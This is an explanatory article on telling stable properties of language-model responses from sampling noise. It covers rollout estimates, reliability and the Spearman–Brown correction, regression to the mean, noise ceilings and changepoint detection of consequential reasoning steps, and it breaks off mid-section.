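# Telling Stable Properties of Model Responses from Sampling Noise

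## What repeated sampling measures and where chance enters

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and software draws one at random, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses, so researchers who want to know what a model tends to do usually sample it many times and count the results. They use the counts to label a question as hard for the model, an answer as consistent, or a reasoning step as important. Such a label may reflect a stable property of the model or only chance in those particular draws, and the two look alike in a table of results. Most methods for telling them apart are old, and most involve repeating the measurement.

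In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how each sentence in a reasoning model's work on a competition geometry problem changed the model's chance of reaching the final answer it went on to give. One sentence, which suggested that there may be "an error in the problem setup", left that chance unchanged. Another, 85 steps later, suggested that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. It uncovered a sign error in the placement of a single point and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. Both sentences are routine self-checks, so a reader could not have told from the wording which one had the larger effect. The difference shows up only in the counts from repeated sampling, so it is important to know how far those counts can be trusted.

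### From samples to labels

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the software picks that token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour higher-scoring tokens, and at zero the software in theory always picks the top-scoring one.

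A rollout is one sampled continuation from a given starting point to the end of the response. The starting point can be a prompt alone or a prompt plus part of a response. Du and colleagues split each response into steps at the blank lines, cut it off after each step, and had the same model continue from each cut 50 times at temperature 1.0. They counted how many of the 50 continuations from each cut ended in the original answer.

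The latent rate, p, is the true probability that a rollout from this point shows the behaviour of interest. Researchers can't observe p, so they estimate it as k/n, where k is the number of hits in n rollouts. With 50 rollouts, an estimate of 52% would mean 26 hits, and 94% would mean 47.

A threshold then turns the repeated answers into a label. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and classed a question as "sure" if the same letter came back at least nine times. If a model picks its most frequent letter with probability 0.85, it will meet this rule in 54% of such rounds of ten, so the label is close to a coin toss even though neither the question nor the model has changed. At a probability of 0.99, the model meets the rule more than 99% of the time. The same rule can therefore give reliable labels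 for some questions and nearly worthless ones for others, depending on how close the model's underlying probability is to the cut-off.

### Value and advantage

Du and colleagues take their measure of a step's importance from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward. The value of a partial response, V, is the latent rate of some chosen outcome when the model continues from there. The advantage of a step is the change in value when that step joins the text:

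advantage = V(text including the step) − V(text before the step)

Advantage compares a step with whatever the model would otherwise have written next, not with a response that lacks the step. A step can therefore be logically necessary and still have zero advantage. If a model evaluating a logical expression would have worked out the same subexpression in nearly every continuation, writing it down has essentially no effect on the expected outcome.

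A step's advantage also depends on which answer it is measured for. Advantage towards the correct answer measures how much the step raised the chance of a right answer. Advantage towards the model's own answer, which Du and colleagues call self-advantage, measures how much the step raised the chance of the answer the model gave. The two are equal when the response ends correctly, as in the geometry example, but can have opposite signs when it ends wrongly. For example, a slip that raises the chance of the eventual wrong answer from 20% to 70% has a self-advantage of +0.5 and will usually have lowered the chance of a right one. Most of their analysis uses self-advantage, which is better suited to finding what drove the model's behaviour than what helped it.

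### How large the luck is

If rollouts are independent and each has the same chance p of a hit, the estimate k/n scatters around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 50 rollouts and a rate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.07, so estimates of 0.43 and 0.57 are both ordinary results for the same starting point. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √(0.07² + 0.07²), or 0.10. Even if a step has no effect, two sets of 50 rollouts at a rate of 0.5 will differ by 0.10 or more in over a third of cases.

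The jump from 52% to 94% is about five standard errors, too large to plausibly attribute to chance. Smaller changes are harder to distinguish from noise. Du and colleagues calculate that when the rate starts near one half, a single comparison with 50 rollouts on each side can detect only a change of about 0.28 four times out of five. Detecting a change of 0.10 equally well would take about 392 rollouts at every cut. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so halving it takes four times as many. Du and colleagues also cite an earlier method for training reward models that used just eight rollouts per step, which gives each estimate a standard error of 0.18 before one estimate is subtracted from another.

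The error is largest in the middle of the range and vanishes at the ends, so the role of chance depends on the task. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems at temperature 0.3. For the average model, about 80% of the problems passed on all five runs or failed on all five. Most of the run-to-run noise came from the remaining fifth. More runs would have made the estimates for those problems more precise, but would not have reduced the uncertainty from testing only 99 problems. If the benchmark score is meant to hold for new problems too, they found, even unlimited runs could narrow its confidence interval by no more than 14% for the median model.

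A steady total can also hide unsteady results on single questions. When Pinhanez and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a small open model, through a general-knowledge benchmark ten times at temperature 0.7, its accuracy averaged 52% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, but it met their nine-in-ten rule on only 25% of the questions. Someone who reran the benchmark and got the same total would learn very little about whether the labels on single questions hold. Not every model shows this gap, since the much larger Llama-3.3-70B met the rule on 96% of questions at the same temperature.

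### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. If no step in a 100-step response changes anything, testing every step will produce five false alarms on average. This average holds even though neighbouring tests share a set of rollouts and so are not independent. Reasoning models write far more than 100 steps. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the thinking-mode responses in Du and colleagues' data had a median of roughly 300 steps, which would mean about 15 false alarms per response.

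This matters more when real changes are rare. Using their own, stricter procedure, Du and colleagues found a substantial self-advantage in only 1.8% of steps in one of their main test sets, which came from a small model with thinking mode off. In a typical hundred of those steps, a step-by-step test that caught every real change would flag about two steps correctly and five falsely.

One statistical correction for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags. But it requires stronger evidence for each flag, and 50 rollouts per step provide little. Du and colleagues report that the procedure loses more real detections as responses grow longer. They instead pool the rollouts of neighbouring steps, so a stretch of 25 steps supplies 1,250 rollouts, compared with 50 for a single step.

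### Two senses of "stable"

A property of a model's responses is stable in the narrow sense if it recurs in new samples drawn with the same model, prompt, settings and scoring rule. In the broad sense, it must also survive changes of wording, grader or the model that generates the samples. Psychologists have long distinguished the two as test–retest reliability and parallel-forms reliability, and Lin (2026) applies the distinction to language models in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses the distinction in its design. The researchers tested repeatability by asking each model 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times each in identical form, and reproducibility by asking each model five variants of each question, 30 times per variant.

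A judgement that is stable in the narrow sense recurs when the same prompt is sampled again, but it may depend on incidental features of that prompt. Lin cites a finding that models' moral judgements shift when the label "Case 1" becomes "(A)". A judgement could recur on every fresh sample under either label and still be an artefact of formatting. But the narrow test has to come first, because nobody can tell whether a change of wording had an effect without knowing how much results vary under identical conditions.

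Both senses allow responses to vary from sample to sample, as long as the rate of a given response recurs. If a model refuses a certain request in 30% of samples, two samples will disagree 42% of the time. This looks like instability if one expects a single answer, but the rate can still be stable. If it is, two sets of 100 samples should each contain about 30 refusals, give or take about five.

### What counts as a fresh draw

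All of this assumes that each rollout is a new, independent draw under the same conditions, which is harder to arrange on commercial services than it sounds.

Setting the temperature to zero does not entirely remove chance, although many researchers do it for that purpose. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports 1,000 completions of the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman, generated by a large open model at temperature zero. There were 80 different texts among them. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

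The cause is that computers round as they add, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On a busy server, that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together, and therefore on other people's traffic. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the texts differ from that point on. When the engineers substituted routines that keep the order fixed regardless of load, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the better of their two deterministic versions took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

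Anthropic tells users in its documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Total scores usually vary only modestly between such runs. *MemCode* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, includes six temperature-zero runs of a pipeline built on GPT-4o-mini, and their overall accuracy spanned 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 1,540. That difference is small for a leaderboard, but it matters to someone labelling those 13 questions. According to the summary in *M-GATE* (2026), Atil and colleagues (2024) had already found that accuracy shifted by a few points between runs at fixed settings.

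The arithmetic still matters at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Reproducibility* that token probabilities vary noticeably from run to run when they lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and much less near 0 or 1. For rollouts at temperature 1, this is probably a minor problem, since it adds a little variation to a draw that is already random.

A more basic drawback of temperature zero is that it shows which answer a model favors but not how strongly. If a one-token answer has a latent rate of 0.55, greedy decoding (the zero setting) will return it practically every time. If the rate is 0.45 and there is one rival answer, greedy decoding will almost never return it. A slight preference then looks like a fixed habit. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, quotes a related warning from the researcher Miller that lowering the temperature may just move the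 variance to a place where resampling cannot reduce it, or may bias the estimate. Temperature zero is also not always available. In the tests for *Specification Before Generation* (2026), two of five vendors' endpoints did not accept a temperature setting for the models used.

Variation between runs may also come from something other than the model's sampling. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), researchers had models repeatedly attack the same vulnerable machine. They later discovered that their code had never set Claude's temperature, so it ran at the default of 1.0 instead of the intended 0.3. Overload errors at the provider had also cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. They concluded that Claude's measured variability mostly reflected the provider's capacity during one seven-hour window.

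Caching can make a variable behaviour look perfectly stable. If a service stores a reply and returns it whenever the same request arrives, 50 requests yield one draw and 49 duplicates, so the behaviour's estimated rate will be exactly 0 or 1. Reusing a fixed random seed can have the same effect. Prompt caching is different and mostly harmless, because it saves only the computation on the shared opening text and the model still samples a new continuation. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models because they might have undisclosed caches. Zhou and colleagues used commercial services, and acknowledge that caching or drift at the provider would violate their assumption of independent runs and that they had nothing in place to detect either.

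Silent model updates can make a stable property look unstable. If a provider changes the model between two rounds of sampling, the second round measures a different latent rate, and a label that was correct in the first round may not recur. Lin lists such updates among the common reasons why studies cannot be replicated. Announced changes can also disrupt a study. On the day of the runs for *Specification Before Generation*, a newer version superseded one of the planned models. The researchers logged the model identifier that the provider returned with every output, but this does not detect updates that keep the same identifier. Drawing both sets of samples in one session, in mixed order, gives some protection against those updates, because a change partway through then affects both sets similarly.

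## The theory of reliability, selection and shrinkage

Psychologists faced the same problem with mental tests. A child who took two versions of a test usually got two different marks, so a gap between two children could come from ability or from luck. Spearman (1904), in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things*, examined how such accidental errors affect a correlation. PMC Lab, in a history of his work, credits the paper with introducing reliability. His approach applies to rollouts with little change. Rollouts are easier to handle in one respect, because the size of the error can be calculated from the rate and the number of samples.

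### Reliability as a share of variance

Suppose a researcher samples a model 20 times on each of many questions and counts its refusals. The latent refusal rates follow a Beta(12,12) distribution, a bell-shaped curve between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two-thirds of the questions have latent rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

Each observed rate is a latent rate plus an error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, writes this as X = T + E, for observed score, true score and error. When the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the true share of the total:

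reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

In the example, the true variance is 0.1², or 0.010. The error variance for a question with latent rate p is p(1 − p)/20. Across the questions, p(1 − p) averages 0.24, so the error variance averages 0.012. The variance of the observed rates is the sum, 0.022. The reliability is therefore 0.010/0.022, or 0.45, so more than half of the variance in the researcher's table is sampling noise.

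For a Beta(a,b) distribution and n samples per question, the same calculation gives a reliability of n/(n + a + b), which here is 20/44, or about 0.45. A single sample per question would have a reliability of 1/25, or 0.04. Reaching 0.90 would take 216 samples per question.

Reliability depends on the items as well as on the sampling. If the latent rates followed the much wider Beta(2,2) distribution, the same 20 samples would have a reliability of 20/24, or 0.83. A researcher who reports 0.83 for a mixed set of questions can't assume the same figure for a set of near-identical ones. If every question had a latent rate of exactly 0.5, the reliability would be zero because there would be no differences between questions to detect, even though each rate would be stable in the narrow sense.

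A highly reliable test can also measure the wrong thing. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the examples of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high and an AI judge that favours whichever answer comes first. Both give repeatable results, so repeating the measurement will not expose the error.

### Two halves and the Spearman–Brown correction

Researchers can't observe the true variance, but they can estimate reliability by splitting the samples. In the example, the researcher divides each question's 20 samples at random into two sets of ten, computes a refusal rate from each set, and correlates the two rates across questions.

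The two rates for a question share its latent rate but have separate errors, so their covariance is the true variance, 0.010. Each rate uses ten samples, which doubles the error variance to 0.024 and makes the total variance 0.034. The expected correlation is therefore 0.010/0.034, or about 0.29.

This is the reliability of a ten-sample score, and the researcher wants the figure for all 20. Let t be the true variance and e the error variance with all the samples. Each half has error variance 2e, so the split-half correlation is r = t/(t + 2e). It follows that

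2r/(1 + r) = 2t/(2t + 2e) = t/(t + e)

which is the reliability of the full set. Putting in 0.29 gives back 0.45. With K times as many samples instead of twice as many, the formula becomes Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r). By this rule, as Stanford AIMS Lab calculates, a 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80 would reach 0.89 at 100 questions and 0.94 at 200.

The correction is named after both Spearman and the British psychologist William Brown because they published it separately in 1910. Brown (1910) tested London schoolchildren for *Some Experimental Results in the Correlation of Mental Abilities*, and his groups included 66 boys from one elementary school, all aged 11 or 12. He kept the groups as alike as possible so that he would not have to correct for irrelevant factors afterwards. This is good experimental practice, but a more uniform group has less true variance and so usually a lower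 reliability, which makes it harder to tell individuals apart.

### Attenuation and the noise ceiling

Errors of measurement also weaken the correlation between two different things. If the errors in x and y are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add nothing to the covariance, but they do inflate both standard deviations in the denominator. The result is the attenuation formula:

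observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose the researcher measures refusals on the same questions in a second model, also with 20 samples per question and a reliability of 0.45. If the two sets of latent rates correlate at 0.60, the observed rates will correlate at only about 0.27, and a reader might conclude that the models refuse quite different questions. Adding more questions would make the 0.27 more precise without moving it towards 0.60, a point Udny Yule made in his textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. Taking 200 samples per question from each model would raise the expected correlation to 0.54.

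One can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.27 by 0.45 to recover 0.60. Spearman (1910) acknowledged that this correction had "met with much opposition", but defended it by arguing that an uncorrected correlation depends partly on how well somebody happened to measure. Caution is still reasonable, because the division multiplies the sampling error by 2.2 in this example and, with few items, can produce an impossible correlation above 1.

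The split-half correlation is a special case of attenuation in which the true correlation is 1 and both halves have a reliability of 0.29. The noise ceiling is another. Suppose the exact latent rates were used to predict the observed rates. The true correlation and the prediction's reliability would both be 1, and the observed rates have a reliability of 0.45, so the prediction would correlate with them at √0.45, or 0.67. In expectation, no predictor that uses only the questions can do better.

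This ceiling matters to anyone who trains a classifier on sampled labels or judges a cheaper method by its agreement with them. A method that correlates with the observed rates at 0.60 has reached 89% of the ceiling, although 0.60 looks mediocre against 1. Turning the counts into categories does not help. If the researcher labels each question above or below average and drops the ties at exactly ten refusals, someone who knew every latent rate would still match only about 77% of the labels.

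The reliability, 0.45, is the ceiling for the share of variance explained (R²), and its square root, 0.67, is the ceiling for a correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites a note by van Bree and co-authors which found that researchers often treat the reliability as the ceiling for a correlation. Someone who made this mistake with the method above would divide 0.60 by 0.45 and report that it reached 132% of the highest possible correlation.

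### Why selected items fall back

Suppose the researcher now searches the table for questions that the model nearly always refuses, and picks one with 16 refusals out of 20, an observed rate of 0.80. Under the Beta(12,12) distribution, only about 6 questions in 10,000 have a latent rate of 0.80 or more, but about 300 in 10,000 will have 16 or more observed refusals. Nearly all of those 300 have latent rates below 0.80 and were refused more often than expected by chance.

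Under Bayes' rule, the Beta(12,12) prior has the same weight as 24 earlier samples with 12 refusals. Adding the chosen question's 16 refusals in 20 samples gives 28 out of 44, so its expected latent rate, or posterior mean, is about 0.64. A re-test of any size has this same expected refusal rate, but a larger one measures the latent rate more precisely.

The chosen question started 0.30 above the mean and should come back 0.14 above it, a retention of 0.45. That figure equals the reliability, and the match holds for every count in this model:

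expected re-test rate = mean + reliability × (observed rate − mean)

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A question at 0.95 should fall to 0.70, and one at 0.20 should rise to 0.36. If someone picks the questions with the lowest refusal rates, rewrites the prompt and samples again, the rates will rise even if the rewrite did nothing. Software that repeatedly keeps the best-scoring of several versions of itself is open to the same error in reverse, since the winning score will tend to fall on a retest.

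The retention of 0.45 is the fraction of the deviation from the mean that remains. Measured from zero, the same fall from 0.80 to 0.64 is a retention of 0.80, which looks far better. The two measures nearly agree for the advantages of reasoning steps, because the average advantage in a long response is close to zero.

The expected retention also depends only on the data used for selection. If a researcher selects questions using half of the 20 samples and checks them on the other half, the selection uses only ten samples, which have a reliability of 0.29. A question observed at 0.80 in the first half is then expected to score 20/34, or 0.59, in the second. A split-half replication therefore understates how well a selection based on all 20 samples would hold up. The Spearman–Brown formula converts the reliability for ten samples into the reliability for 20. The following values all come from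 the same Beta(12,12) distribution.

| Samples used for selection | Reliability | Ceiling for a correlation | Expected re-test of an item observed at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

### The diagnostic and the remedy

A re-test and a shrinkage estimate both deal with this inflation, and people easily confuse them. A re-test is a diagnostic in which the researcher draws new samples for the chosen items and records how far the effect falls. For an item chosen at an observed rate of 0.80, the new samples alone give an unbiased estimate of its latent rate, whatever the distribution of rates across questions.

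Shrinkage is a remedy that needs no new samples. The researcher pulls each observed rate towards the group mean by an amount that depends on the reliability, and reports 0.64 instead of 0.80. This requires estimating the variance of the latent rates from the data. In the example, the observed variance is 0.022 and the average error variance is 0.012, so that variance must be about 0.010. Stanford AIMS Lab describes the same subtraction for estimating how much models differ in ability. Unlike the re-test value, the shrunken value depends on the accuracy of this estimate and the assumptions behind it.

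Mixing the two corrections causes errors. Suppose the question chosen at 16 out of 20 gives 13 refusals in 20 new samples. Pooling the raw counts gives 29 out of 40, or 0.73, which is still too high because luck in the first 20 samples helped the question get chosen. The new samples alone give 0.65. Shrinking that 0.65 again, as if the first 20 samples did not exist, gives 0.57, which is too low. Adding all 40 samples to the original distribution uses all the data consistently and gives 41 out of 64, or 0.64.

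Reliability is also the benchmark for the diagnostic. If an effect keeps 0.45 of its size and the reliability of the selection data was 0.45, sampling noise explains the whole fall, and there is no reason to suspect that the model changed. The selected effects can still be real. In the example, the chosen question is more likely than average to draw a refusal, but by less than the first count suggested. Retention well below the reliability across many selected items would be a reason to look for another cause, such as a silent model update between the two rounds.

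### What the formulas assume

The arithmetic above treats the items as exchangeable, which means that before seeing the counts, we have no reason to expect a higher rate for one item than for another. This assumption often fails. If the question at 0.80 belongs to a recognisable group, such as requests about weapons, with an average refusal rate of 0.70, then its estimated rate should move towards 0.70. With the same weight of 24 samples on the group mean, the shrunken rate is 0.75, so pulling it to 0.64 would overcorrect.

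Independence of errors matters even more for the split-half method, because noise shared by both halves looks like a true difference. If replies are cached, for example, the two halves agree perfectly and the estimated reliability is 1, even if every question has a latent rate of 0.5.

The same mistake is harder to notice with advantages. Suppose that no step in a response has any effect and every rate is 0.5. The researcher estimates the value before each step from 50 rollouts and the value after it from another 50, but splits only the second set into halves. The researcher then subtracts the same baseline, with the same error, from both halves. The resulting advantage estimates correlate at about 0.33, which Spearman–Brown raises to 0.50, even though every true advantage is zero. Splitting the baseline rollouts as well removes the problem.

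The constant retention also requires that the distribution of true effects not have heavy tails, meaning a few very large effects among many tiny ones. The effects of reasoning steps probably do have heavy tails, since Du and colleagues found a substantial self-advantage in only a small minority of steps. Suppose that 2% of steps raise a rate by 0.40, that the rest have no effect, and that the measured changes have a standard error of 0.10. The reliability is then 0.24, and the linear formula would shrink a measured jump of 0.42 to about 0.11. But chance alone almost never produces a jump that size, so Bayes' rule applied to the actual distribution gives a 99% probability that the effect is real and an expected value of 0.40, which is almost no shrinkage.

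A measured jump of 0.20 in the same data has an expected true value of 0.008. The linear formula would shrink it only to 0.05, which is several times too high. With heavy tails, one average retention figure can combine large effects that persist almost fully with small ones that vanish. Researchers should report retention separately by the size of the original effect, or fit a distribution that allows for many zeros.

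### Where split-half estimates fail

A single estimate can differ considerably from the expected values in the example. With 50 questions and a true split-half correlation of 0.29, estimates of the correlation have a 95% range of roughly 0.02 to 0.53. After the Spearman–Brown correction, the researcher could report a reliability from 0.03 to 0.69. With 1,000 questions, the corrected range narrows to about 0.38 to 0.52. More samples per question also help because they raise the reliability. With 200 samples on each of 50 questions, the corrected figure would usually fall between 0.81 and 0.94.

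The choice of split adds variation. There are 92,378 ways to divide 20 samples into two sets of ten. With 50 questions, changing the random split would typically shift the correlation by about 0.1 on the same data. Anyone who tries a few splits and reports the best is selecting on noise again. Averaging over many random splits removes this source of variation, but it can't make up for having few questions.

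When the items hardly differ, about half the correlations will be negative by chance. A negative reliability has no meaning and no real square root, so researchers usually replace it with zero. They don't adjust the estimates that are too high by chance, so the average is biased upwards. With 50 questions, a single split and no true differences, the average estimated ceiling for a correlation would be about 0.2, when it should be zero.

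Unequal noise is a separate problem, because one reliability coefficient then covers items measured with very different precision. Suppose half of the questions have ten samples each and the other half have 100. The reliability of the whole table is about 0.43, but it is 0.29 for the first group and 0.81 for the second. The first group also produces most of the extreme scores. About 9% of its questions will show a rate of 0.80 or more, compared with fewer than 1% in the second group. A researcher who selects the highest-scoring questions and expects a retention of 0.43 will see less, because nearly all of those questions come from the noisier group.

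Stanford AIMS Lab describes a related problem on leaderboards. The strongest models can answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, so the benchmark fails to separate them. Its reliability coefficient can still be high because it averages over all the models.

### How accurate are estimated ceilings?

Maier and colleagues provide the most careful recent analysis of these estimates. Researchers in their field show people the same stimuli several times, record their brain responses, and measure how well an AI model's internal activity predicts them. The stimuli correspond to questions, and the repeated presentations to rollouts. Maier and colleagues derived exact formulas for several ceiling estimators, checked the formulas on simulated recordings, and compared the estimators' behaviour with three real datasets. The mathematics carries over quite directly to sampled labels, though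 they did not test it on a language model's responses.

One estimator is the split-half method with the Spearman–Brown correction. Another, which Maier and colleagues call the across-trial variance method, needs no split. It estimates the noise from the scatter of repeated measurements on each item and subtracts it from the total variance. In the refusal example, an item with observed rate q contributes q(1 − q)/19 to the noise estimate. These contributions average 0.012 over the questions, which leaves 0.010 of the total 0.022 as true variance. The reliability is therefore 0.45, and the ceiling is 0.67, as before. The divisor must be 19, one less than the number of samples. Dividing by 20 would raise the reliability to 0.48, and Maier and colleagues list this among the common mistakes.

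They prove that if every repetition has the same underlying signal, the variance method recovers the true ceiling apart from an error that shrinks as the number of stimuli grows. The split-half method does too if there is an even number of equally noisy repetitions. Rollouts from one model, prompt and setting fit this case well, because the latent rate is the same for every draw.

Both methods underestimate the ceiling if the signal itself differs between repetitions, as it does when each repetition comes from a different person's brain. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of repetitions. Something similar would happen if each "repeat" of a question used a different wording, so that case needs a design that separates several sources of variance. Maier and colleagues warn that the size of the shortfall can't be determined from the data alone, since many combinations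 of signal and noise reproduce the same estimates. They recommend treating the estimated ceiling as a lower bound and reporting a range, from the model's raw score to that score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1.

The bias is instead upward when the signal is weak and the stimuli are few because, as explained above, the estimates cannot fall below zero. Their error bound then falls with the fourth root of the number of stimuli, so halving it takes 16 times as many stimuli. The simulations showed this upward bias when there were few repetitions and the true ceiling was low. Noise shared between repetitions also biases every estimator upward, as in the caching and shared-baseline examples.

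They recommend applying 2r/(1 + r) to each split, averaging the results over many splits, and only then replacing a negative average with zero and taking the square root. Changing the order introduces extra bias. For an odd number of repetitions, which can't be split evenly, they prefer the variance method.

### Permuted baselines

A permuted-label baseline shows what result a split-half analysis would give if the items did not differ. The researcher randomly shuffles the responses among the items, reruns the whole analysis, and repeats both steps many times. Shuffling removes any true differences between items but leaves the number of items, the number of responses and the correction unchanged. The original result is evidence of true differences only if it is clearly higher than the shuffled results.

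Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) used this check on human answers in *Pseudowords as probes*. In each of two experiments, 60 Italian speakers answered 50 questions about which of two options was closer in meaning to a target. One side of the comparison was always an invented word, such as "mavinchi". Some questions produced near-consensus and others an even split, and the researchers wanted to know whether that pattern came from the questions themselves. They randomly split the participants in half 1,000 times and correlated the two halves' answers. The median corrected correlations were 0.847 and 0.900, compared with −0.005 and −0.006 after shuffling.

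The gap is too wide for chance to be a credible explanation for the differences between questions. However, the figures are high largely because of the number of people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 0.847 from 60 people corresponds to 0.65 from 20 people and about 0.08 from one. Chen and colleagues' test also doesn't quite match their aim of showing that each question's level of disagreement was stable. They correlated the share of people who chose each option, but shares of 0.3 and 0.7 represent the same level of disagreement, so correlating the disagreement scores would have been a more direct test.

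The refusal example would beat the baseline by a much smaller margin. With 50 questions, shuffled data produce split-half correlations that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14. An expected correlation of 0.29 would clear the usual 5% threshold only a little more than half the time, so a failure to beat the baseline would be weak evidence that the questions are all alike. With 1,000 questions, the same correlation would clear the threshold easily, but the reliability would still be only 0.45. Beating the baseline shows that some true differences exist, but how far to trust a single label depends on the size of the correlation.

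Shuffling also cannot detect errors shared between the two halves, because it breaks them up along with true differences. An analysis that reuses one baseline for both halves, or that draws on cached replies, will therefore score higher on the real data than on the shuffled data even when no real effect exists. Catching such errors requires data whose true effects are known in advance.

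## Simulated responses whose truth is known

Simulation lets a researcher count a labelling rule's mistakes, which is impossible on real responses because their latent rates are unknown. The researcher chooses a rate for each point in an imaginary response, simulates the counts from 50 rollouts per point, and applies the rule to those counts. The rule makes a mistake when it labels a step that didn't change the rate (a false label) or leaves a jump unlabelled (a miss). *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) lists this full knowledge of the truth as a key advantage over real datasets, where the underlying process is unknown.

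The drawback is that the results hold only for the kinds of data the researcher simulated. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, distinguish simulations that show a method can work from simulations that try to break it, and advise researchers to ask whether the simulated data favour one method over another. Du and colleagues ran both kinds, with series lengths and rates drawn from their real responses. This is more realistic than usual. Of the 97 studies Morris and colleagues reviewed that simulated data from a parametric model, 69 based none of the model's values on real data.

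### Two rules for finding steps that matter

The responses came from open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all with thinking mode off, and from the smallest model with thinking mode on. Each response gives one count out of 50 for each cut. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the latent rate by more than 0.1 in either direction, and they compared two rules for finding such steps.

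The simpler rule runs a two-proportion z-test at every step. It divides the difference between the observed rates before and after the step by the standard error of that difference, and flags the step if the result would be unlikely under a null hypothesis. The usual null is that the rate did not change. For the simulations, Du and colleagues used the null that the rate changed by no more than 0.1, which builds their definition of a consequential step into the test. Near a rate of one half, the test then flags only observed changes of about 0.26 or more, compared with 0.20 under the usual null. It therefore raises fewer false alarms, which makes it a stronger competitor.

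A researcher can add the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to this test. Each step has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most (i/m) × q, and flags every step up to that rank, where q is the tolerated share of false alarms among the flags. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, illustrate it with 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095, was for a reduction in deaths. The Bonferroni correction rejects this finding because it requires a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. With q = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts it because 0.0095 is below (4/15) × 0.05, or 0.013.

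The second rule, changepoint detection, looks at the whole series. It assumes that the rate stays level for a stretch, jumps, and stays level again. If a stretch contains K hits in N rollouts, its cost is

cost = −[K log(K/N) + (N − K) log(1 − K/N)]

The misfit score is lower when a single level explains the counts well. Extra boundaries never make the fit worse, so the rule adds a fixed penalty for each one and picks the set of boundaries with the lowest total of misfit and penalties.

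Suppose that ten points have an observed rate of 0.50 and the next ten have 0.65. The negative log-likelihood is 681.9 if they are treated as one stretch and 670.3 if they are split at the jump. The split reduces it by 11.6, which exceeds the penalty of 6, so the rule draws a boundary. With only five points on each side, the same rates would give a reduction of 5.8, and the rule would not draw one.

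There are about 10^90 ways to divide 300 points into stretches, too many for software to try. Du and colleagues used the PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) algorithm, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. The best division of the first s points is the best division up to its last boundary plus one final stretch. PELT therefore works forward through the series, reusing earlier results and discarding candidate boundaries that can no longer be part of the best answer. It always finds the lowest total, which can be missed by binary segmentation, an older and faster method that adds one boundary at a time.

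To set the penalty, Du and colleagues simulated 1,000 flat series for each combination of model, mode and dataset, then chose the smallest penalty at which PELT found a boundary in at most 2% of the series. The penalty was 5 for the short responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, 8 for the long thinking-mode responses to AIME problems, and 6 for almost everything else. At a single boundary chosen in advance, a saving of 6 corresponds to a z-score of about 3.5, which would occur by chance about once in 1,900 tries. The penalty has to be this strict because PELT searches every position for the most favourable one.

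A boundary must then pass two filters, the first of which tests the size of the jump. With a uniform prior, the level on each side has a Beta(1 + K, 1 + N − K) posterior. The procedure draws 100,000 pairs of levels and keeps the boundary only if at least 95% of the pairs differ by more than 0.1 and the 95% interval for the jump excludes zero. In the example with ten points on each side, the observed jump is 0.15, but only about 94.5% of the pairs would differ by more than 0.1, so the boundary would narrowly fail. With 25 points on each side, more than 99% would, and the boundary would pass.

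The second filter checks the boundary's location by sliding it across the neighbouring stretches and measuring how much worse the fit becomes. If any other position comes within two units of log-likelihood, the procedure discards the boundary because more than one step could have caused the jump.

### Why pooling helps

The smallest change that a single comparison will detect 80% of the time is approximately

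(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

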